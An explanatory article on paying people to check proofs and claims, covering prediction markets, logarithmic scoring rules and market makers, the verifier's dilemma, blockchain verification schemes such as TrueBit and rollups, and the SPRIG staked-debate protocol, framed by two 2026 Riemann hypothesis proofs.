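# Prediction markets and bounties for checking proofs and claims

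## Claims, bounties and market prices: the basic concepts

Prediction markets and bounties are two ways of paying people to find out whether a claim is correct. A bounty is money that a sponsor promises for a stated result, such as finding an error in a published proof. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payment depends on how a question turns out, and observers read the price as an estimate of the outcome's probability. Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have proposed using both to check mathematical proofs, scientific findings and factual claims, where an error can survive because nobody gains from looking for it. The claimer is the person or program that asserts the claim, and a verifier is anyone who works to find out whether it holds.

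### A proof of 940 pages

On 20 November 2026 Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft in which the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo tries to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about where certain functions tied to the prime numbers equal zero. Masullo had worked on the proof for twelve years without AI, and the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, according to APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026). Both men knew it had gaps, and Masullo had hoped to spend another year repairing it before publishing. Within eight hours of the release, somebody had used AI to find errors, according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026). Vakil said that Masullo would have to resolve the reported problems before anyone could accept the proof (IANS, 2026).

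The question of whether the argument works still has a definite answer. A formal proof is a list of sentences in which each is an axiom, an assumption or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier ones, so a computer can check every step. Mathematicians almost never write proofs this way. In *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts*, Carré, Gabriel and colleagues (2021) describe readers as accepting a written proof when they are confident that they could, if asked, fill in enough detail for a computer to check it. Readers are rarely asked to do this. They may disagree about whether a missing step is an omitted detail or a hole in the proof, but a step that nobody could ever fill in is wrong regardless of who reads it.

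Proofs are hard to check partly because they take so long to read. Carré and colleagues note that the average paper in *Annals of Mathematics* grew from fewer than 17 pages in 1950 to more than 58 in 2020. Journals seldom pay referees, even for finding mistakes. Amateurs have much to gain from submitting a proof of a famous conjecture, but the experts who could refute it gain nothing by doing so. Some attempted solutions of Hilbert's sixteenth problem, a question about the curves that polynomial equations trace out, went unrefuted for decades.

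A second event on the same day helps to distinguish three questions that people often confuse. A few hours before Vakil's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the original Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is some 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed the proof the next day.

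The original hypothesis is true, but Alpöge's result doesn't settle whether Masullo's proof is valid, because a true statement can have broken proofs and Masullo's draft also covers a wider family of functions. Whether a given body will accept a proof by a given date is a separate question. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the problem, is withholding the money from Alpöge's proof until mathematicians understand it and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). A valid proof guarantees that the statement is true, but an invalid one doesn't show whether it is false. A valid proof may not be accepted until later, and an invalid one may be accepted if referees miss an error. Anyone who offers money on a claim has to choose whether payment depends on the truth of the statement, the validity of a particular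 proof, or its acceptance by a particular body.

### An error bounty and a one-dollar contract

The simplest offer is a bounty for the first verifier who exhibits an error. The sponsor may also require the claimer to deposit a stake, which the claimer forfeits if someone finds an error. When a verifier finds an error, others can inspect the specific step that fails. An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the proof is sound or that nobody looked. When errors are rare, checking stops being profitable and the remaining errors go undetected, a problem that researchers call the verifier's dilemma.

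The other instrument is a contract that pays $1 if a statement is settled as true and nothing otherwise. Settlement means deciding what the contract pays, and the decision may rest on a panel's verdict or, in mathematics, a machine-checked proof. The economist Robin Hanson's *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990) describes how to create such contracts without anyone bearing a risk. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and the other worth $10 if it does not. Exactly one coupon will pay, so the bank always holds the $10 it will owe. Buyers then trade the coupons separately. If the rain coupon sells for $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance of rain.

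That reading rests on the following argument. Someone who believes that a claim has a 70% chance, and who cares only about average profit, expects to gain 10 cents on every one-dollar contract bought at 60 cents. Their buying pushes the price up. At 80 cents, the same person would sell. The price can settle only when nobody with money to spend still thinks it is wrong. It then estimates the chance that the contract pays out, which may differ from the chance that the claim is true. A contract on the truth of the Riemann hypothesis should now trade near $1, while one on whether the Clay Institute pays out by the end of 2027 could sell for much less. A buyer would learn little from either price about Masullo's page 600.

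Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evidence Markets* that a prediction market reveals what the crowd believes, but each trader's evidence stays private. An error bounty produces evidence if someone finds an error, but it provides no running estimate in the meantime.

### When the price is not the average belief

The argument above relies on the assumption that traders do not mind risk and have enough money to act on their opinions. When their money is limited, the price can be far from their average belief. Suppose 100 risk-neutral traders have $1 each. Sixty of them give a proof a 61% chance of being valid and the other forty give it 5%, so the average belief is under 39%. At a price of 60 cents, the sixty optimists spend their $60 on 100 contracts that pay if the proof is valid. The forty pessimists spend their $40 on 100 contracts that pay if it is invalid, at 40 cents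 each, and the market balances.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) proves that when risk-neutral traders hold different beliefs, the price only fixes the midpoint of an interval that must contain their average belief. If the traders have equal budgets and the price is p, the interval runs from p² to 2p − p², so a price of 60 cents on a $1 contract is consistent with an average belief anywhere from 36% to 84%.

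Risk aversion also distorts the price. In *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, Chen and Pennock (2012) give the price at which a trader is indifferent to a tiny trade. This price weights each outcome's probability by how much an extra dollar would be worth to the trader in that outcome. Suppose a claimer gives her own proof an 80% chance of being correct, but her career would suffer if it failed, so a dollar would be worth twice as much to her in that case. Her indifference price for a contract that pays $1 if the proof holds is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or about 67 cents. She would sell the contract at 70 cents, even though she believes it is worth 80, to insure herself against the proof failing.

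Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied to Manski by giving conditions under which the price equals the average belief, and found that the two are usually close for a broad class of models. In Manski's model, traders bet everything they have when the price differs even slightly from their belief. Real people seldom do this, so his interval seems closer to a worst case than to the typical error.

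Real prices need correcting. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket with the eventual outcomes. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before settlement corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Weather contracts erred the other way in their last two days, when their prices were too extreme. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that prices on Kalshi's sports markets matched outcomes in the middle of a contract's life but diverged from them near the end. Such corrections need thousands of settled contracts of the same sort, which a market on a single proof doesn't have.

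### Paying one person to be honest

A sponsor who trusts one verifier's judgement can ask that verifier for a probability instead of running a market, then pay according to the report's accuracy once the question is settled. The obvious payment formula rewards exaggeration. Under it, the sponsor pays r dollars if the proof is valid and 1 − r dollars if it is not, where r is the reported probability. A verifier who believes the proof is 70% likely to be valid earns 58 cents on average by reporting 0.7, but 70 cents by reporting 1.

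A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which stating one's true probability maximises the expected payment. The logarithmic rule, which the statistician I. J. Good introduced in 1952, pays b ln r if the claim proves true and b ln(1 − r) if it proves false, where b is a positive number that sets the scale. For a verifier who believes the claim has probability v, the expected payment E(r) and its slope are:

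E(r) = b [v ln r + (1 − v) ln(1 − r)]

E′(r) = b [v/r − (1 − v)/(1 − r)] = b (v − r) / [r(1 − r)]

The slope is positive while r is below v and negative once r is above it, so the best report is r = v. Logarithms of numbers between 0 and 1 are negative, but the sponsor can add a fixed fee to make the job worth taking without changing the best report. Anyone who reports 1 on a claim that turns out false loses an unlimited amount.

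Economists call a scheme incentive-compatible when each participant does best by reporting or acting honestly. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) points out that the logarithmic rule is guaranteed to have this property only for people who are neutral towards risk and who ignore the later effects of what they report. An expert who will get a second chance to report may do better by staying silent or lying the first time.

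### Hanson's logarithmic market maker

A sponsor who uses a scoring rule to question ten verifiers gets ten separate probabilities and has to pay for each. An ordinary market produces a single probability, but it needs people on both sides of a trade. If one person knows something about an obscure lemma and everyone else is aware of their own ignorance, nobody will trade with that person, and the price won't reflect what they know. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) combines the two methods. The sponsor posts a starting probability. Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one, and receives the new one's score minus the old one's. Each participant in effect pays off the previous one, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the last and first probabilities, however many people take part.

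With the logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the probability from p to p′ receives b ln(p′/p) if the claim turns out to be true. If the claim turns out to be false, the trader receives b ln[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)], which is a loss whenever p′ is above p.

Traders need not see any of this, because the same scheme can run as a program that sells one-dollar contracts. Such a market maker always quotes a price and trades with anyone, at a bounded loss to its sponsor. Let q1 be the number of contracts sold that pay if the claim is true, and q0 the number that pay if it is false. Chen and Pennock derive the cost function

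C = b ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q0/b))

and the program charges each buyer the increase in C that the purchase causes. The price of a contract on the claim is the rate at which C rises with q1:

p = e^(q1/b) / (e^(q1/b) + e^(q0/b))

Taking logarithms gives b ln p = q1 − C. A trader who buys x contracts on a true claim pays the rise in C and collects x dollars, so the profit is b ln p′ − b ln p, the same as the gain under the scoring rule. If the price starts at 1/2 and the claim is true, the final price cannot exceed 1, so the sponsor's loss (payouts minus receipts) cannot exceed b ln 2. By symmetry, the same limit holds if the claim is false.

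If b = 100 and a proof's contract starts at 50 cents, the sponsor risks at most $69.31. A verifier reads the proof, estimates an 80% chance that it is valid, and considers how far to move the price.

| Price after the trade | Contracts bought | Cost | Profit if valid | Loss if invalid | Expected profit at 80% belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.70 | 84.7 | $51.08 | $33.65 | $51.08 | $16.70 |
| $0.80 | 138.6 | $91.63 | $47.00 | $91.63 | $19.27 |
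| $0.90 | 219.7 | $160.94 | $58.78 | $160.94 | $14.83 |

Stopping at 80 cents pays best, which agrees with the algebra. Suppose a second verifier then finds what looks like a fatal gap and puts the chance that the proof is valid at 5%. Moving the price from 80 cents to 5 would earn her 100 ln(0.95/0.20), or $155.81, if the proof is invalid. The first verifier's $91.63 loss would cover most of that, and the sponsor would pay the remaining $64 or so.

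She would, however, lose $277.26 if she were wrong. With only $100 to lose, she can push the price no lower than 29 cents, so onlookers will see a 29% chance that the proof is correct even though the best-informed person gives it 5%. According to *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012), a trader with a small budget on a two-outcome question moves the price straight towards her belief, and the new price is a mixture of her belief and the earlier price. A smaller b would let her move the price further with $100, but it would also shrink the reward for finding the gap, since every gain scales with b.

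### The proposal to bet on science

Hanson conceived the larger scheme well before the formula. In a 1990 paper, a version of which appeared in *Social Epistemology* in 1995, he began with the complaint that universities reward academics more for telling a good story than for being right. He proposed "idea futures", markets in which anyone could bet on disputed scientific questions. The odds would serve as the public measure of expert opinion, and a panel of judges would deliver a verdict, perhaps decades later, if one was still needed.

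Hanson's main example was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died in 1930, when his contemporaries still called it impossible. In Hanson's retelling, Wegener offers a small bet at odds that imply a 20% chance. His opponents must then either leave the odds there or bet money to lower them, because ridicule alone will not change them. In another story, a foundation subsidises a market on the mass of the neutrino instead of choosing whom to fund. A laboratory spends about $300,000 on a measurement, trades on the result before announcing it, and comes away with $400,000.

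Hanson raised most of the difficulties himself, including thin trading and the cost of judging. For thin trading, he also suggested a remedy, a subsidised automatic market maker that would lose money only to people who moved the price towards the eventual verdict. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling can save science* (2015) recounts how the idea reached laboratory science. Over drinks at a bar, Anna Dreber described a psychology study that she thought was "cute, but unlikely to be true", and Thomas Pfeiffer brought up Hanson's paper. Economists at the Stockholm School of Economics later set up a market on which psychology findings would fail to replicate.

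## When checking a claim pays

### A fixed chance of error

A verifier deciding whether to read a proof weighs a certain cost against an uncertain reward. Suppose that checking costs c, that the claim is false with probability f, that a check finds an existing error with probability d, and that a sponsor pays a bounty R for an error. A verifier who cares only about average profit will check when

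f × d × R > c

If reading a proof takes $100 worth of time and the bounty for finding an error is $2,000, a verifier who never misses an error breaks even when 5% of such proofs are wrong. A verifier who finds only half of the errors breaks even at 10%. If only 1% of proofs are wrong, the bounty must exceed $10,000 before checking is profitable even for the verifier who never misses an error.

The verifier's dilemma follows, since f falls as claimers get better. Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch and colleagues described the problem under that name in 2015 for miners, who compete to add blocks of transactions to a blockchain, a shared public ledger. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) explain that miners are supposed to check each other's blocks for free, but anyone who skips the checks gets a head start on the next block. They blame this problem for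 a split in Bitcoin's ledger that temporarily disrupted the network on 4 July 2015.

### When the claimer responds

The inequality treats f as fixed, but a claimer who knows how often verifiers check may adjust how often she makes false claims. Suppose a false claim gains her G if nobody catches it and costs her the stake S if a verifier does. Assume also that a true claim gains her nothing extra and that a check always finds the error.

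Neither side can settle on one course of action. If the verifier always checked, the claimer would never make a false claim, and the checks would be wasted money. If the verifier never checked, the claimer would always make false claims, and checking would pay. The only equilibrium is one in which both act unpredictably, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. Let a be the probability that the verifier checks. Then

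verifier indifferent: f × R − c = 0, so f = c/R

claimer indifferent: (1 − a) × G − a × S = 0, so a = G/(G + S)

A false claim goes undetected with probability f × (1 − a). The table uses the same $100 cost and a gain of $8,000 from an undetected false claim.

| Bounty R | Stake S | Claims that are false | Claims checked | False claims that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,000 | 5% | 80% | 1% of all claims |
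| $2,000 | $8,000 | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| $4,000 | $2,000 | 2.5% | 80% | 0.5% |

Quadrupling the stake doesn't reduce the number of false claims, and more of them go undetected. A larger stake makes cheating less attractive at any given rate of checking, so claimers cheat less at first. Checking then becomes unprofitable, and verifiers cut back until cheating is worthwhile again. A larger bounty does reduce the number of false claims, because checking stays profitable even when they are rarer.

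These figures assume that the sponsor sets the bounty separately from the stake. Many schemes instead pay the verifier out of the claimer's stake. If R equals S, the chance that a claim is false and goes undetected is c/(G + S). This chance falls as the stake grows, even though verifiers still check less.

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, study a system of this kind. An optimistic rollup processes transactions away from a main blockchain and posts claims about the results, which stand unless someone disproves them within a set period. The verifiers, called validators, deposit stakes of their own and lose an amount L if a false claim gets through. This extra loss lowers the error rate to c/(R + L), but it also means that raising the claimer's stake can make the system slightly less safe. Their example has $1 billion at risk, a $1 million stake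 for the claimer and a $100,000 stake for the validator. By their formula, raising the claimer's stake to $10 million would make an undetected false claim about 8% more likely, and only increases beyond $10 million would help. They expect real systems to be safer than the model predicts, since some validators are altruistic or care about their reputations.

No choice of bounty and stake escapes the dilemma completely. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves this for any scheme in which verifiers report only "success" or "fail", honest claims always pass, and checking costs something. Universal honesty is not an equilibrium in such a scheme, because if everyone else were honest, a verifier could report "success" without checking, receive the same payment and save the cost of the check.

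The game describes deliberate false claims, whereas most errors in proofs are honest mistakes. These mistakes help keep verifiers checking. If more than 5% of claims contain one, the verifier in the first row of the table checks every claim, and deliberate cheating is never worthwhile. If fewer do, deliberate false claims bring the total up to 5%. The model also covers carelessness, because G can be the months a mathematician saves by not rechecking her own proof.

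### Rivals who split the reward

A public bounty attracts several verifiers, who have to share the money if more than one finds the error. Return to a fixed error rate and suppose that n verifiers decide independently whether to check, each with probability a. The chance that anyone checks is

Q = 1 − (1 − a)^n

Together they expect to collect f × R × Q and to spend n × a × c. If some of them check and some do not, checking must earn zero profit on average, so the two amounts are equal. Suppose that the expected reward for a lone verifier is twice the cost, or fR/c = 2, as it would be with the numbers above if 10% of claims were wrong. The condition becomes

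2 × [1 − (1 − a)^n] = n × a

With two verifiers, the solution is a = 1, so both check. With three, the equation reduces to 2a² − 6a + 3 = 0, so each checks with probability a = 0.634, and the chance that at least one checks is Q = 0.951. In a very large crowd, each person almost never checks, but the expected number of checkers, k, approaches the solution of 2(1 − e^(−k)) = k, which is about 1.59. The chance that anyone checks is then about 80%.

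| Verifiers who could check | Chance that each one checks | Chance that anyone checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 63% | 95% |
| 5 | 36% | 89% |
| 10 | 17% | 84% |
| Unlimited | Near zero | 80% |

Adding potential verifiers therefore makes it less likely that anyone checks the claim. The bounty would cover two checks, but members of a crowd cannot tell whether two others have already started. A sponsor could fix this by inviting only two people. With an unlimited crowd, the sponsor would have to multiply the bounty by about 2.3 to get a 99% chance of a check.

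*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) finds the same limit in a model of bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws in software. Search costs differ between people, and each person knows only their own. In one example, the prize is 1, each searcher has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, and the lowest possible cost is 0.25. A lone searcher with that cost would expect to win 0.5, twice the cost, but the chance that someone finds the flaw approaches only 79.7% as the crowd grows.

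The chance of success rises toward that limit, from 48% with ten people to 74% with a hundred, because a larger crowd contains more people who find searching little burden. Adding people to a small crowd can still lower the chance. In another example it falls from 99.99% with two people to 99.23% with four before it recovers. If the burden of searching ranges down to zero across people, an unlimited crowd is certain to succeed, so a few people who read proofs for pleasure could help more than a larger prize.

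The result changes again when the claimer responds. She cares only whether anyone checks, so the chance that at least one verifier does must return to G/(G + S), however many there are. Adding verifiers then raises the share of claims that are false, because verifiers who share the bounty need a higher error rate to make checking worthwhile. In the first row of the earlier table, 5% of claims are false with one verifier. The rate would be 7.8% with three verifiers and 10% with an unlimited number.

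Mamageishvili and Felten find the same pattern in an example where a check costs $1. Going from one validator to twelve lowers each validator's chance of checking from 99.9% to 44% and raises the rate of false claims from 0.9 to 5.3 per million. They recommend that rollups use as few validators as possible, with some allowance for machines that go offline.

### A market maker as a bounty

A subsidised prediction market also pays for checking. Under Hanson's logarithmic market maker, with a subsidy of scale b, moving the price from p to p′ earns b ln(p′/p) if the claim is true. A verifier who learns the truth for certain can move the price to $1 or to zero. If she starts out agreeing with the market that the claim is true with probability p, her expected profit from learning the answer is

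p × b ln(1/p) + (1 − p) × b ln[1/(1 − p)] = b × H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the claim, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, in natural units. It is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. The table gives the profits for b = $1,000.

| Price before the check | Profit if the claim is true | Profit if it is false | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
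| $0.50 | $693 | $693 | $693 |
| $0.90 | $105 | $2,303 | $325 |
| $0.99 | $10 | $4,605 | $56 |
| $0.999 | $1 | $6,908 | $8 |

If a check costs $100, verifiers will stop when the price reaches about 98 cents. This creates a verifier's dilemma within the market, because nobody has a reason to investigate the remaining 2% chance of error. Keeping verifiers at work until the price reaches 99.9 cents would require a liquidity parameter, b, of about $12,600, and the sponsor could then lose almost $8,800 if the price started at 50 cents.

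Unlike an error bounty, a prediction market pays something for confirming a claim, though very little once most people believe it. It also takes most of the reward for refuting a claim from the traders who bet that it was true. Suppose traders push the price from 50 to 99 cents and a verifier then finds a fatal error. She earns $4,605, of which $3,912 comes from the earlier buyers and $693 from the sponsor.

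Checking is more attractive to a verifier who disagrees with the market price. If the price is 99 cents but she thinks there is a 10% chance of error, she can expect to make about $144 by trading without checking, or about $470 by checking first. The check is therefore worth about $325, as it would be if the price were 90 cents. A less reliable check is worth less. If she agrees with a price of 99 cents but would find an error only half the time, her expected profit drops from $56 to about $25.

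All these figures hold only if the contract eventually settles correctly and she trades before anyone else with the same information. If several people check at once, whoever trades first takes the profit, and the crowding problem returns.

### Forced errors and jackpots

If people stop checking because errors are too rare, a sponsor can add errors deliberately. Teutsch and Reitwießner used this idea in TrueBit, a system for paying strangers to run computations that are too large for the Ethereum blockchain. They rejected a flat fee for checking because a verifier could take the money without checking anything. They also rejected a plain bounty because verifiers would not check unless they expected to find errors.

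In TrueBit, the claimer prepares a correct answer and an incorrect one and publishes a hash of each, which is a short fingerprint that fixes the answer without revealing it. A random draw then determines which answer she must submit, and about once in every thousand tasks it is the incorrect one. The draw depends partly on a secret number she chose in advance, so verifiers must decide whether to challenge before they can know whether the error was forced. Those who challenge a forced error win a jackpot, and the claimer reveals her correct answer so the customer still gets it.

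When a verifier challenges an answer and the claimer defends it, they narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which Ethereum can check with little work. The SPRIG protocol narrows disagreements about mathematical proofs in a similar way.

To cover the checks that find nothing, the jackpot must be at least the cost of one check divided by the rate of forced errors. (Teutsch and Reitwießner write "times", but multiplying would give a jackpot smaller than the cost of a single check.) For a $100 check and one forced error per thousand tasks, the minimum is $100,000. Since TrueBit never pays out more than a third of its jackpot fund at once, the fund would need $300,000.

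Forced errors do not make checking any cheaper. A $100,000 jackpot every thousand tasks costs $100 per task, the same as the price of one check. The scheme collects that money through a tax on customers, which the paper estimates at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation. Part of the tax allows for the extra pay people may demand for work with such irregular rewards.

Large jackpots also attract fraud. If each challenger received an equal share, one person could collect several shares by using several accounts. TrueBit therefore halves the total payout for every additional challenger. But an attacker who comes across a forced error can challenge it a hundred times, which makes the jackpot almost worthless. Honest verifiers may then give up and leave her next false claim unchecked.

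The proposed solution is for verifiers to choose tasks at random, so that an attacker cannot steer them away from a particular one. With an average of five honest verifiers per task, the chance that no honest verifier chooses a given task is below e^(−5), or about 0.7%.

Zack Lawrence found another weakness after the first version of the design appeared. A claimer could publish her secret number early, proving that no error was forced and no jackpot was available. Verifiers would then have little reason to check her answer. The remedy is to discard the answer, burn half of her deposit and give the other half to whoever reports the disclosure.

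### Planted errors in a bug bounty

A sponsor can also plant errors without asking the claimer to produce them. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024), Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske show that one planted bug is enough to get the full benefit, and that it helps most when the sponsor has a small budget or places a high value on finding the real bugs. A prize for a real bug is a weak incentive because the bug may not exist. Each dollar offered for a planted bug attracts more people, since the bug is certain to exist and the sponsor can make it easy to find.

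The worked example has two potential searchers, whose search costs lie between 0 and 1. A real bug exists with probability one half, anyone who searches for it finds it half the time, and finding it is worth 2 to the sponsor. With a budget of 0.5 and no planted bug, each person searches with probability 12%. Moving part of that budget to a prize for finding a planted bug raises this to 22%, and the sponsor's expected gain, after paying the prizes, rises from 0.088 to 0.111. With a budget above about 0.94, planting a bug brings no benefit.

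The model assumes that anyone who searches for errors searches for all of them. In practice, someone could find an easy planted error on page 3 of a proof, collect the prize and never reach page 600. TrueBit avoids this because a verifier has to redo the computation to recognise either a planted error or a real one. In a written proof, the planted error would have to be about as hard to find as a real one. Readers would also have a faulty text until the sponsor corrected it.

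The sponsor also has to show that it planted the error deliberately. Gersbach and colleagues suggest publishing a cryptographic commitment before the search begins and opening it at the end. A zero-knowledge proof is more demanding, but it would convince searchers from the start that a planted error exists without showing them where it is.

### Random attention tests

A scheme can also test whether verifiers have done the work without planting errors. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes such a test for rollups. After the claimer posts a fingerprint of the rollup's current state, the system occasionally picks one validator at random. That validator must supply the two numbers that combine to produce the fingerprint. Anyone who has repeated the computation will know these numbers. A validator who fails to answer in time pays a fine.

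If the system runs a test with probability t and there are N validators, each faces a test with probability t/N. A validator who believes the claimer to be honest will still do the computation if

c ≤ (t/N) × fine

When this holds, there is an equilibrium in which all validators check and the claimer is honest. Lee puts the cost of running a validator at $600 a month, or about 14 cents for each ten-minute period. With ten validators and a fine of $498, the system needs to run a test in only 0.28% of periods, or about 0.4 times a day, so each validator faces a test roughly every 25 days. (The paper gives 75 days, but its own figures imply 25.) But the fine only motivates validators who have already joined, so a scheme would also have to pay each validator at least 14 cents per period to make joining worthwhile.

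Mamageishvili and Felten describe a version that pays validators for correct responses. Each validator must post a short message if a number computed from the result and the validator's private key falls below a threshold. A validator without the result cannot tell whether a message is due. If the payment is large and messages are rarely due, the system's expected cost is close to the cost of the checking alone.

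Both tests show that a validator knows the result, but not that the validator computed it, so a lazy validator might buy it from someone else. They also require the computation to have a single answer with a short fingerprint. Reading a proof produces no such fingerprint, so an equivalent test is hard to design unless the proof is formal.

### Claimers who challenge themselves

A stake deters false claims only if the claimer loses it. When a successful challenger receives the whole stake, a claimer can open a second account, challenge her own claim and collect the money. Lee's *Hollow Victory* (2025) describes how this would work on a rollup. The claimer posts a false result and waits. If an honest validator challenges it, she starts another dispute from her second account and makes sure it finishes first. If the winner receives a share w of the stake S, the claimer loses only (1 − w) × S.

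According to Lee, most rollups give the winner nearly all of the stake, so this loss would be close to zero. Arbitrum, one of the largest, guarantees the winner only 1%, although its governing body can award more.

The usual remedy is to burn part of the stake or pay it into a common fund, which means claimers have to lock up more money. In the running example, a $2,000 stake that goes entirely to the verifier keeps the error rate at 5% as long as the claimer cannot challenge herself. If the scheme burns half, the stake has to be $4,000 to leave the same reward. If the verifier gets only the 1% that Arbitrum guarantees, the stake has to be $200,000.

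Burning ensures that a claimer who challenges herself still loses something, but it doesn't help an honest verifier who paid for a check only to find that someone else had challenged first. Lee suggests holding rewards in escrow or using a commit-reveal procedure, in which challengers submit a sealed challenge and open it later. Sealing would stop the claimer from waiting to see whether anyone had caught her before she challenged herself.

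She may not need a second account. Lee shows that she could offer the challengers an auction in which the highest bidder's dispute is guaranteed to finish first. Challengers would bid almost the full reward because the losing bidders get nothing from the dispute, so she would recover most of what she would have lost. If nine bidders' valuations of the reward are spread evenly over a range of $100, the winner gains only $10 on average, before the cost of taking part.

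### Is honesty a dominant strategy?

Some designers claim that stakes can do better than the equilibrium derived above. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a protocol for "trustless verification under uncertainty", in which claimers post a bond B and anyone can challenge them. They require

B > F/P

where F is the cost of a challenge and P is the estimated probability that an error exists. They argue that any false claim then gives challengers a profitable opportunity, so the claimer has no reason to cheat and "truth-telling is strictly dominant".

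Their condition can be rearranged as P × B > F, which is the inequality that opened this section, applied to a verifier who never misses an error. With a $2,000 bond and a challenge that costs $100, it requires an error rate above 5%. But if honesty were dominant, claimers would never cheat, the error rate would fall below 5%, and the condition would fail. If errors never occur, no finite bond can satisfy it. When claimers and verifiers respond to each other, P settles at F/B, where a challenge breaks even.

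The argument appears to work because it uses P for two different probabilities. In the challenger's calculation, P is the chance that a result is wrong, while in the claimer's it is the chance that someone will challenge a wrong result. The first can be 5% when the second is 80%, as in the earlier example.

The calculation also omits the claimer's gain from an undetected false claim. Honesty is strictly dominant only if it is the best strategy whatever everyone else does, but a claimer who expected nobody to check would gain $8,000 by cheating. Zhao and colleagues' theorem shows that everyone being honest is not even an equilibrium if honest work always passes and checking costs something.

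Shi and Joo acknowledge part of the problem, noting that challengers may consider the chance of error negligible in tasks that attract little attention. They suggest funding some challengers to investigate regardless of profit. This would make honesty the claimer's best response if the sponsor committed to checking more than G/(G + S) of all claims, because cheating would then lose money on average.

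Stakes then work as intended. With a gain of $8,000 and a stake of $2,000, the sponsor has to check just over 80% of claims, at a cost of about $80 per claim. Raising the stake to $72,000 cuts the share checked to just over 10% and the cost to about $10 per claim. Deliberate errors do not return, because the hired verifiers keep checking even when they find nothing. The sponsor still needs a way to tell whether the verifiers are reading the proofs, which is why Teutsch and Reitwießner rejected flat fees.

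## Staked debate over the steps of a proof

An error bounty needs somebody to decide whether a reported error is real. With a written proof, the two sides often disagree about this, and journals leave the decision to an editor. In 2021 Carré and colleagues proposed SPRIG (Smart Proofs via Recursive Information Gathering), a protocol that leaves the decision to a computer without requiring a formal proof of the whole argument. The claimer's side adds detail only where a verifier, called a skeptic, bets money that a step is wrong.

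### How a debate runs

The claimer posts a proof sketch and deposits a stake. A sketch is a short list of statements in a formal language, ending with the theorem itself. Each statement may rely on the theorem's assumptions and on the statements before it. The claimer doesn't have to justify any of them yet.

Any skeptic can question a statement by depositing a bounty before a time limit expires. Anyone may then answer, within a further time limit, by posting a more detailed sketch of that statement with a stake of their own. Skeptics can question the new sketch in the same way. Whoever opens the debate sets the stakes, bounties, time limits, maximum lengths and number of levels in advance. The only acceptable answer at the last level is a formal proof, though anyone who already has one can post it at an earlier level.

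A claim stands unless a question about it goes unanswered, and a question counts as answered only if some answer to it stands. Whether the theorem stands is therefore decided by starting at the bottom of the debate and working up. Carré and colleagues point out that ordinary refereeing never specifies whether a proof is presumed wrong until proven correct or correct until proven wrong. In SPRIG, a step counts as correct until someone pays to question it, and then as wrong until someone answers.

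Since a skeptic can pick out any statement, each has to be true on its own. A proof by contradiction starts from an assumption that turns out to be false, so its steps have to state that assumption, in the form "if the theorem failed, then this would follow".

SPRIG was designed to run as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the deposits and pays them out automatically. Two earlier proposals, Mathcoin and Qeditas, also put mathematics on a blockchain, but required a machine-level proof of every result.

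### Who receives the stakes and bounties

Each answer has an "up" stake and a "down" stake. If the answer fails, the up stake goes to the skeptic whose question it was meant to answer, and the down stake goes to the skeptic whose question defeated it. The opening claim has only a down stake because it doesn't answer a question.

| Event | Payment |
|---|---|
| A claim stands | Its owner recovers the whole stake. If it was the first successful answer to a question, she also collects that question's bounty. |
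| A claim fails | The up stake goes to the question it tried to answer. The down stake goes to the first question about it to expire unanswered. |
| A question receives an answer that stands | The skeptic loses the bounty to the first such answer. Later answers earn nothing and lose nothing. |
| A question expires unanswered | The skeptic recovers the bounty, and collects the claim's down stake if this was the first question to defeat it. |
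| Someone submits a formal proof | The computer's verdict decides whether the up stake returns to its owner or goes to the skeptic. The contract burns a fee for the computation either way. |

A skeptic keeps the up stake of every failed answer, even if somebody later answers the question successfully. This discourages people from submitting many weak answers to a question in the hope that one will survive.

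### A debate about prime numbers

Carré and colleagues use the proof that there are infinitely many primes to show what a sketch looks like. It has three statements, in which N! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N:

1. For any N of at least 2, no whole number from 2 to N divides N! + 1.
2. For any N of at least 2, there is a prime larger than N.
3. There are infinitely many primes.

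Suppose Alice posts this sketch with a stake of $100. Bob doesn't see how the second statement follows from the first, and deposits a $20 bounty to question it. Carol answers with an up stake of $10, a down stake of $30 and two more detailed statements. One is that every prime factor of N! + 1 is larger than N, and the other is that a prime larger than N therefore exists.

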